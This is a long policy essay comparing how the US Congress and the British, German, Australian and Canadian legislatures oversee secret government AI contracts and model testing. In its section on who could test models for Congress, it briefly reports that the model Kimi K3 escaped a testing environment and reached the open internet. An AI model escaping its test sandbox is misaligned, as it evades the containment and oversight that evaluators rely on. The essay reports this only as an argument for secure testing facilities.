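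The office kept publishing for a while. In July, it and Britain's AI Security Institute published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It also assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released in mid-June. In late 2024, by contrast, it had published results for Anthropic and OpenAI models. For much of 2026, then, the public could more easily learn what the government thought of Chinese models than of the American models on its classified networks.

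The rules for testing also became less public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was discussing secret safety measures with AI companies and that lawmakers had criticised its "ad-hoc" approach. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

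By October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and coordinate with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on other evaluations. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing *The Information*, described plans for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

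In November the Associated Press reported that the office answered informally to the White House, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, puts the office's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the office more influence and money.

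Both views are plausible, but the move could make the work harder for Congress to examine. Kratsios and Cairncross hold Senate-confirmed posts, and committees can call them to testify, but their advice to the president may fall under the same privilege that limited the JEDI review.

### An agreement with no budget line

CAISI's announcement mentions no payment to the companies. If the government pays nothing, most controls that depend on money do not apply. No dollar threshold would require notice to the defence committees, and no award would appear on USAspending.gov. GAO can still ask CAISI for its papers, but probably has no audit clause giving it access to the companies' records. Appropriators can find CAISI's $10 million in the budget without learning which companies have given it access or on what terms.

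Responsibility is also divided between committees. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee CAISSI's parent institute. The Science Committee also led the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up the government's civilian AI research programme (House Science Committee, 2026). The NSA answers to the intelligence and armed services committees, CISA to the homeland security committees, and the Treasury to the banking and tax committees. One model could pass through all these agencies without any committee seeing the whole process.

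The intelligence committees have the best legal position, because they can demand material on the NSA's intelligence activities. But the NSA could argue that testing an American company's product is cybersecurity work rather than intelligence. The Science Committee would normally depend on letters and subpoenas, and it rarely handles classified programmes.

A test can have consequences serious enough that its results need checking. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that the department apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards, before the new testing process could have started. To judge whether the danger was real, a committee would need the technical evidence behind the order.

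No law establishes CAISI, so the commerce secretary can change its role without Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for putting it into law, partly because so many officials have competed for control of AI testing. Congress could then require a yearly classified list of every early-access agreement, paid or unpaid, with the models tested and the results, sent to each committee concerned.

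### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes an old problem of secret government worse. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which summarises a 2025 book, Deeks describes national security decisions as a black box, because Congress has few staff and limited expertise and classification hides the decisions from the public. Agencies that use AI for secret work put a second black box inside the first, because neither users nor programmers can generally see why a model gave a particular answer.

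Even officials with access to a secret AI system may not understand its decisions, which makes the usual oversight questions less effective. Lawyers cannot easily judge whether a system is lawful if they cannot trace the data that trained it. When a recommendation turns out to be wrong, the commander, the agency and the company can each blame someone else. Officials who do not know why a model chose a target cannot justify the choice to a committee. Deeks points out that secrecy encourages carelessness and groupthink, though she does not accuse officials of bad faith.

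Patel (2025) argues in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that members of Congress may not know whether AI helped to write an intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. The Iranian school strike is an example, since even Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part.

Deeks recommends a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute, or at least a duty to report such uses to Congress. Another proposal is a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff of experts. Deeks also hopes that allies, states and technology companies will restrain the government where Congress cannot.

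One objection is that the inner box is less opaque than Deeks suggests. *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a Higher Education Whisperer blog post responding to a talk Deeks gave in Australia, argues that engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. Frontier models readily do this, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. It can help an analyst find a mistake but would be weak evidence in an investigation.

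Committees do not need to understand a model's inner workings to ask how often it is wrong compared with analysts doing the same task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see its effects. Deeks's argument is strongest where testing is difficult, for example when a model recommends a strike and nobody later learns who was in the building. For translation or image recognition, secrecy seems a larger obstacle than the model's opacity, because testers could measure the errors if they had access.

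Patel agrees with most of the diagnosis but doubts some of the remedies. The covert action law requires a report on each operation, while an AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. Congress would have to decide which decisions or incidents should trigger a report, and members and their staff might not understand the technical material they received. A rule could avoid part of this problem by requiring reports on changes instead of every use, such as the first use of a model for choosing targets or the removal of a safeguard.

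Patel also doubts that companies will restrain the agencies, because they push hard for military use of AI. The Pentagon's later break with Anthropic supports both sides, since Anthropic did refuse but its competitors signed.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once created an expert committee for a secret technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, and a joint committee of nine senators and nine House members to oversee the agency. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a study of whether Congress could copy the model, reports that scholars have called the joint committee perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress.

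The law required the agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Pentagon's atomic work and required every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested. The committee insisted on getting information before officials had made up their minds, while it could still influence them. After 1951 some decisions, such as sharing restricted data with another country, had to go to the committee 30 days before they took effect.

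It also had the staff to use what it received. It had about 20 staff at any one time, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could hire technical experts, set their pay and borrow people from the agencies. Members faced no term limits and did not have to give up another committee seat to join, so many stayed for years and learned the subject.

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under President Eisenhower, withheld information on the grounds that it was confidential advice to the president, and the committee fought him for years. Strauss declined another term in 1958. At the confirmation hearings, his successor assured the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

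Admirers credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile Navy leaders, and with most of the country's progress in civilian atomic power. In each case, the committee persuaded the government to build something. Its members believed in nuclear energy, and when they were angry with the agency, it was usually for moving too slowly.

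The close relationship worried even some committee members. Representative Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the agency. People also moved between the two. James Ramey, a lawyer, left the agency to become the committee's top aide in 1956 and then returned to the agency as a commissioner, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history. In 1976 Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

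The committee also withheld information from other legislators. Senator Stuart Symington spent 18 years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after joining the joint committee in 1971. Three years later Congress passed his bill requiring the joint committee to report to both chambers every year, in unclassified form as far as possible, according to the White House file *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974).

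By August 1977, when Congress abolished the joint committee, many members had become more concerned about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress kept the legal duty, however, by requiring the new energy secretary and the nuclear regulator to keep the ordinary committees "fully and currently informed".

A joint committee on AI could develop the same problem. Deeks notes a bipartisan belief that AI will decide the competition with China, which resembles the atomic energy committee's faith in nuclear technology. Members who became experts in military AI would hear mostly from the Pentagon and its suppliers, and the technology's strongest supporters would be the most likely to volunteer. The committee Deeks proposes would face less of this risk because it would act as a think tank and would not need exclusive control over legislation. Congress could reduce the risk further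 by letting other committees see the same documents and by restricting staff from moving directly to AI companies.

Copying the atomic committee's power would be harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not veto executive decisions without passing a law, so a new committee would lack one of the old one's best tools. The government owned most of the atomic programme, whereas private companies own the frontier models. Many committees also already claim a share of AI policy. When the 9/11 Commission recommended the atomic model for intelligence in 2004, a senior Republican Senate aide told Roll Call that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004). Congress did not adopt the idea.

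The intelligence committees already have the same legal right to be "fully and currently informed" that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. They lack its undivided authority, and perhaps its determination to use that right.

### Who could test models for Congress

Hiring engineers for the existing committees would be the quickest improvement. A few cleared specialists could not test a model themselves, but they could tell a chair which test results to request and recognise a misleading answer. Pay is the main obstacle, since AI companies can offer many times a congressional salary. Letting the committees set their own staff pay, as the atomic committee could, would help, as would recruiting engineers on leave from universities.

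Congress could hire an outside group to test the models, or a research centre whose staff already hold clearances. Budd points out that the leading laboratories already let independent groups examine their models. The testers would need to be independent of both the companies and the Pentagon, which rules out many of the best candidates, because most depend on one or the other for money or access. Testing also needs secure facilities. Khanna's letter describes how Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet.

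Patel favours an expert board inside the executive branch with access to classified information, similar to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. Such a board would gain access to secret systems more easily than anyone from Congress, but a president could also disable it more easily. In January 2025 Trump removed the privacy board's Democratic members, leaving it without enough members to act.

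GAO seems best placed to do most of this work, because it already has staff with security clearances and its reviews continue when control of a committee changes. It would need more engineers and a new legal right to test models, since the audit clause in prototype agreements lets it read a company's records but not run the model. Congress could require every agreement for a frontier model on a classified network to let GAO's testers use the deployed version, with the same instructions and filters that the military uses.

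The Pentagon could object that testers would learn how to defeat a system in use, and that each test takes time from busy units. Testing a copy of the system inside the Pentagon's own network would address much of this objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". GAO could start with whichever model replaced Claude in Maven, and give it a few hundred old intelligence reports for which analysts already know the right answers.

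## Secret contracts before other parliaments

Officials have usually signed a secret contract before Congress starts asking about it. Congress's defence committees get 30 days' notice of some programmes but have no formal power to stop them. Germany's parliament approves large military purchases individually before the defence ministry signs the contracts. Britain, Australia and Canada, like the United States, mostly examine contracts after signature, but they use different kinds of bodies and place different limits on what legislators learn.

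| Body | When it acts | Can it read the contract? | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | After signature | On request | Ministers can withhold information, and the prime minister clears its reports |
| UK: National Audit Office, which reports to the Public Accounts Committee | After signature | Yes | Departments cannot normally refuse the auditors, but secrecy limits what they publish |
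| Germany: Budget Committee | Before signature | It receives a proposal that sets out the purchase | The governing parties, if they hold a majority on the committee |
| Germany: confidential committee for intelligence budgets | Before each year's spending | It can ask for files | The parliamentary majority, which chooses its members |
| Australia: Auditor-General | After signature | Yes | The Attorney-General can keep findings from Parliament |
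| Canada: committee of security-cleared parliamentarians | After signature | On request | Ministers can withhold information, and the prime minister can cut its reports |
| Canada: expert review agency | After signature | Yes, apart from cabinet secrets | No minister can refuse it access on security grounds |

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Most British legislators never see classified papers. Parliament leaves their review to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose nine members come from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, the two houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. According to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the ISC oversees the spy agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, as well as intelligence work in the defence ministry and two other departments.

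Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, agency heads must give the committee the information it requests unless a minister vetoes the request. A minister may veto it if the information is too sensitive, or if the minister would also refuse it to an ordinary parliamentary committee. The committee can therefore request a contract, but a minister may be able to withhold it.

The government can also limit what the committee publishes. The agencies can ask it to remove passages that would damage their work. If the committee refuses and an agency expects serious damage to national security, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The report then goes to the prime minister, and the committee cannot publish it while it contains anything that would harm the agencies' work. Asterisks mark each cut in the published report.

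The prime minister can use this step to delay a report. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election. The report did not come out until July 2020, partly because Parliament had no such committee in the months after the election.

The committee has come closest to examining an AI contract in its inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing, on which frontier models generally depend. It opened the inquiry in May 2021. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, received a "closed" report on 5 January 2026, and the government sent back a closed response on 6 March, according to Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*. The members may have questioned the agencies hard about their suppliers, but other legislators have received only a few sentences thanking the committee for its work.

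The committee is also short of staff. In 2013 the government allocated its office 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the office had nine posts and £1.425 million, while the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The office's staff work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees. The committee accuses the Cabinet Office of interfering with its office, and says these problems have at times left the committee unable to perform its legal functions.

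Ministers say the arrangement gives a small group of legislators real access. In February 2026 a member asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officers who misled it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered that the 2013 act was designed to give the committee the access it needed, according to *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. This is a reasonable defence of the veto on publication, since agencies will be franker with people who cannot publish at will, but it does not explain why the committee should have fewer staff than in 2013.

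A GCHQ contract for a frontier model would fall within the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee. A model that army planners use probably would not, because the committee covers only the intelligence side of the defence ministry. The House of Commons Defence Committee could ask about that model, but it has no regular access to classified papers.

### Chevaline and the auditors

Auditors have access to more of the defence ministry. The National Audit Office (NAO) audits departments' accounts and examines whether departments spend money well, but it may not question the merits of a policy. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons with a statutory right to the documents the audits need. The NAO reports to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which is chaired by a member of the opposition and questions the senior civil servant responsible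 for each department's money.

That civil servant, the department's top official, must ask the minister for a written order to proceed with any purchase he or she thinks would be poor value, and the auditors and the Public Accounts Committee learn of it. This duty can apply before a contract exists. An official who doubted a hurried AI deal could use this rule, but one who believed in the technology would have no reason to.

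Chevaline, a secret upgrade of Britain's Polaris nuclear missiles, showed how little Parliament could learn from the defence budget. It added hardened warheads and decoys because ministers in the early 1970s feared that the missiles might no longer get past the defences around Moscow. Small groups of ministers in Conservative and Labour governments kept the project going. Parliament did not learn of its scale until 24 January 1980, when development was almost finished and Defence Secretary Francis Pym announced that it would cost about £1,000 million.

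Parliament had been voting for the money all along. In May 1980 a peer asked which heading in the published estimates had carried the spending, and a minister named a single broad defence vote, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. Ministers still would not give yearly figures. Pym told the Commons that a breakdown would reveal the project's timetable, and that this was not in the national interest (Hansard, 31 January 1980). Soviet planners could have used such figures to estimate when the new warheads would enter service, but without them Parliament could not find out when costs had risen out of control.

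The original price was disputed for years. In January 1982 Lord Jenkins of Putney suggested to the government that the first estimate had been less than £450 million (Hansard, 1982). The ministry had given the Public Accounts Committee its own figures in 1981, and the committee's report criticised the ministry for keeping so large a cost from Parliament for so long. The ministry then agreed to tell the committee about its major projects. In 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell revealed Zircon, a planned spy satellite costing about £500 million, and accused the ministry of breaking that agreement.

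In its report on the ministry's 2024–25 accounts, the committee still complained of insufficient transparency over "ever-increasing nuclear expenditure", which had reached £10.9 billion, or 18 percent of the defence budget. UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that the committee wants a new mechanism for examining these programmes. If Parliament still cannot track spending on the largest item in the defence budget, it is unlikely to notice an AI model that costs a few million pounds. The NAO could read the contract for such a model, but only if someone decided it was worth auditing.

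### British questions about AI companies

The British government has published more about its dealings with AI companies than the Pentagon has, but very little about binding contracts. By March 2026 it had signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Such memorandums state what the two sides hope to do together and normally are not legally binding. The July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers the possible use of its models in justice, security and education.

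Legislators could read these documents but found them vague. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reports that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the OpenAI text "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees on data security. When later asked about public data, the government said it was committed to transparency, security and the responsible use of new technology.

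In March 2026 a member asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the published texts and gave as examples Anthropic's work on an assistant for the government's website and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. The reply, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, lists no deliverables. The understandings may contain none, in which case any real obligations are in the purchases that follow.

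The British defence ministry's agreement with Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven system, is one of those purchases. According to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, the agreement is worth £240.6 million over three years from April 2026. The ministry chose Palantir without competition on 17 December 2025 and could sign from 30 December, after a short standstill over Christmas.

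Parliament got its first proper chance to ask about the deal on 10 February 2026, when the Conservative defence spokesman, James Cartlidge, used an urgent question, which obliges a minister to answer in Parliament that day. He asked why British firms had not been allowed to compete, and raised questions about the influence of Peter Mandelson, the sacked ambassador to Washington, on the ministry's contracts (Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026)). Later, 37 members signed a motion on the subject, but such motions rarely lead to a debate or a vote.

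The previous government had signed a similar agreement in 2022, and a minister said the new one covered existing services and protected the continuity of critical defence work. That concern is reasonable because switching suppliers in a running military system is risky, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude. But the same argument will apply to the next renewal, and no parliamentary body had a say in this one. According to Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026), the money came from the ministry's existing budgets, so the agreement did not need separate Treasury approval.

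Members should have been able to read at least part of the contract. Under the Procurement Act 2023, departments must publish such contracts within 90 days or announce that they are withholding them for security or commercial reasons. The ministry did neither. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, reported that it had offered a redacted copy "on request", which the act does not provide for, and then blamed an "admin error". On 12 November, more than six months after the deadline, the contract was still missing. Amin writes for Democracy for Sale, a newsletter that campaigns against hidden influence in politics, but anyone can check that the contract is missing. Transparency International found that departments had not published three in ten contracts under the act, so the lapse may be ordinary carelessness.

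The newsletter had also used freedom of information requests to show that Palantir led a review of how the ministry buys software while the ministry was awarding it the £240 million contract. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) report in *Revealed* that the company recommended less paperwork and the expansion of existing contracts without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one of the company's 35 recommendations outright. Legislators had to learn about the review from journalists, as with the advice that the Pentagon gets from its AI suppliers.

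The whole House of Commons can order ministers to produce papers by passing a motion known as a humble address, a much stronger tool than any question. In November 2018 it used one to demand the government's legal advice on leaving the European Union. Ministers withheld the advice, the House found them in contempt on 4 December, and they published it the next day. Congress has never made an attorney general comply so quickly. But the government had no majority at the time, and a government with one can normally defeat such a motion.

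On testing, too, Parliament relies on what companies and ministers choose to share. A written answer of 3 December 2026, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), confirms that the AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI, still tests leading models before their release. The companies give it access by agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British regulation.

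### Germany: approval before signature

Any German defence purchase above €25 million needs the consent of the Budget Committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The defence ministry negotiates a contract, agrees a proposal with the finance ministry and sends the proposal to the committee, which can approve it, reject it or attach conditions. The proposal sets out what the ministry wants to buy and what it will cost, and the members discuss it behind closed doors. They do not necessarily read the whole contract, but they see the deal while the ministry can still change it.

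Defence Minister Boris Pistorius says the Bundestag budget committee's consent allows the ministry to conclude its contracts, according to the ministry's announcement *Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. The committee handled 103 contract proposals worth more than €83.5 billion in 2025, according to Grosswald's *Germany's Defence Procurement*. Much of that came in December, when it approved 30 projects worth €50 billion, including €21 billion of personal equipment for soldiers and civilian staff, as Defence Industry Europe's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* reports. No group of legislators can study 30 military contracts closely at once, but the committee did attach conditions linking the equipment programme to the army's personnel planning.

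In February 2026, the committee approved the ministry's purchase of combat drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, although nobody knew the contracts' final size. It capped each contract at €1 billion and required the ministry to return for approval before ordering more, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Grosswald's *Signal No. 2 · Bundestag loitering-munition* (2026) calls this "control-by-instalment" because the companies could start production while parliament kept its say over the scale.

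The committee also discussed who owned the suppliers. The Green party objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark Defence, one of the manufacturers. Pistorius said he shared the concerns about Thiel personally but that the relevant question was how the company was governed. The objection did not stop the purchase, but the minister had to answer it before the ministry could go ahead. Warren, by contrast, was still asking about the choice of Reflection two months after the Pentagon had announced its agreement.

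A rule like Germany's would have the same gaps as the American price thresholds, but it would have brought all four of the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements before legislators if it applied to their maximum values. Approval in stages would suit these agreements even better than it suits drones. A committee could let the Pentagon try a model on a small scale and require it to return with test results before signing a production deal.

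The rule has critics in the German government. In August 2025 Annette Lehnigk-Emden, who headed the armed forces' procurement office, reopened the debate about the €25 million threshold, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). Inflation has made that a small sum in military buying, and officials have to spend time preparing each proposal while Germany is trying to rearm quickly. Raising the threshold would let the committee concentrate on the big contracts, but it would review fewer AI deals.

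Approval also makes legislators partly responsible for the result, so a member who voted for a system has less reason to expose its failure later. The governing parties normally hold a majority on the committee and seldom humiliate their own minister. In the United States, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling prevents Congress from giving a committee a binding veto over the Pentagon. Congress could achieve nearly the same effect by withholding money for an AI agreement until it passes a further law, or by relying on custom, as the appropriations committees do when the Pentagon asks to move funds between programmes.

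Germany uses a much smaller body, the *Vertrauensgremium* (confidential committee), for its spy agencies. The Bundestag elects its members from the Budget Committee. They examine the agencies' detailed spending plans in secret and approve them before the agencies get the year's money, while the rest of parliament votes only on a total for each agency. They can demand files and question officials, and a small group of federal auditors checks the secret accounts for them.

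The Greens went to the Federal Constitutional Court after the other parties left them off the five-member panel that then approved the intelligence budgets. In January 1986 the court ruled against them, with two judges dissenting. It held that parliament may entrust secret budgets to a few members, and that the majority may leave a party out to protect secrecy. The court largely accepted the government's argument that every additional reader makes a leak more likely and that members of the panel act for the whole parliament. It is harder to accept that they act for the whole parliament when the majority picks them, because the party it leaves out may be the one most likely to object.

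If Germany's foreign intelligence service bought a frontier model, this committee could learn of it before the money was spent. However, it would see a line in a spending plan and could miss a model listed under general computing, just as American committees missed the spy satellite agency's headquarters.

### Australia: the Hawkei audit

Australia's Auditor-General, an independent officer with legal power to demand documents, can read any defence contract after it is signed. In 2018, after he had read one and written his findings, a minister stopped him from reporting some of them to Parliament.

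The Hawkei is an armoured four-wheel-drive vehicle that the Australian arm of the French company Thales builds in Victoria. The Australian army ordered 1,100 of them for about A$1.3 billion. Auditor-General Grant Hehir examined whether the defence department had got value for money. On 28 June 2018 Attorney-General Christian Porter issued a certificate under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997, which barred Hehir from publishing parts of his report. According to press reports, the missing passages compared the Hawkei's price with that of a cheaper American vehicle.

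Section 37 lists several grounds for such a certificate. Porter relied on harm to security, defence or international relations and on unfair damage to commercial interests. Both grounds were plausible, since details of a vehicle's protection would help an enemy and Thales hoped to sell the Hawkei abroad. The certificate keeps the information out of the published report and also bars the Auditor-General from disclosing it to either house, a committee or an individual member, even in a closed session. He may still give the full report to the prime minister and the responsible ministers, so the people who made the purchase can read criticism that legislators cannot see.

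Hehir published the rest in September 2018 and said the omissions left him unable to express a clear conclusion. Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit opened an inquiry into the certificate, held two public hearings and published its *Report 478* in April 2019. The inquiry obtained letters from Hehir and Porter, according to the committee's *Additional Documents*. The committee could require both men to explain their actions but could not lift the certificate.

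Letting governments withhold audit findings because of commercial harm is dangerous for AI contracts, since almost any useful finding about a model could damage its maker. An auditor might report that one company's model made twice as many translation errors as a rival's, or cost three times as much. If an audit of Anthropic's work for Australia's Office of National Intelligence compared Claude with other models, the Attorney-General could keep the comparison from Parliament without showing that publication would endanger anyone. A better rule would allow commercially harmful findings to be removed only from the public version, and let a cleared committee read what was removed.

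### Canada: a cleared committee and an expert agency

Canada divides oversight between legislators and specialists. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, which Parliament created by law in 2017, has members from several parties and both houses, who hold top secret clearances and swear an oath of secrecy. The government appoints them, and they report to the prime minister, who can order cuts to their reports before Parliament receives them. A minister can also refuse them certain operational information, or stop a review of a current operation, on national security grounds.

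Ministers argue that the arrangement protects secrets Canada receives from its allies, who might share less if legislators could publish freely. The law also requires the published version to disclose that the prime minister has ordered cuts. Opponents answer that although the committee's members are parliamentarians, it is not a committee of Parliament because it lacks the House of Commons' power to order documents.

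The disagreement peaked in 2021, when the House ordered the government to hand over uncensored papers about two scientists it had dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government sent the papers to the cleared committee instead. The opposition parties, which together held a majority, rejected this, and in June the House summoned the head of the public health agency for a reprimand from the Speaker. The government asked a court to block disclosure, then dropped the case when an election was called that August.

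The parties eventually agreed instead that a small group of members with clearances would read all the papers and three retired judges would decide what the public could see. In February 2024 the government published hundreds of pages. The members concluded that officials had withheld much of the information to spare the agency embarrassment, not to protect national security.

The same method would fit a dispute over an AI contract. The members could check OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" clause against the company's public promises, and neither the Pentagon nor a hostile committee chair would decide what was made public. The Canadian case took nearly three years, but much of that time was spent arguing about who should read the papers, a delay that a standing panel of judges could avoid by starting at once.

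The other Canadian body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), has no legislators. It began work in 2019 and consists of appointed experts with a permanent staff. NSIRA says it reviews the spy agencies and the security work of every other federal department, including National Defence. By law it has full and timely access to all their information except cabinet secrets, so officials may not withhold a contract on the grounds that it is too sensitive. But in past reports NSIRA has complained about slow and limited access to files at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA.

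On 27 October 2025, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers that it was starting a review of AI across the country's national security work (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, 2025). The review covers how the security agencies define, use and oversee AI. Marie Deschamps, NSIRA's chair, wrote that it would highlight "potential gaps or risks", according to a news report carried by CJME.

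The Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned to start a pilot project in early 2026 to assess AI tools for transcribing audio and translating documents (CFJC Today, *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security*, 2026). Reviewers could examine a tool while the service was still deciding whether to keep it, and compare its errors with those of human translators. No American body has announced a review of AI across all the intelligence agencies.

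NSIRA does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. When it does, the agencies will have to respond and say how they will carry out the recommendations they accept, but they can reject any of them. NSIRA cannot cut an agency's budget, so any pressure to comply would have to come from Parliament, whose members will see only the published version of the findings.
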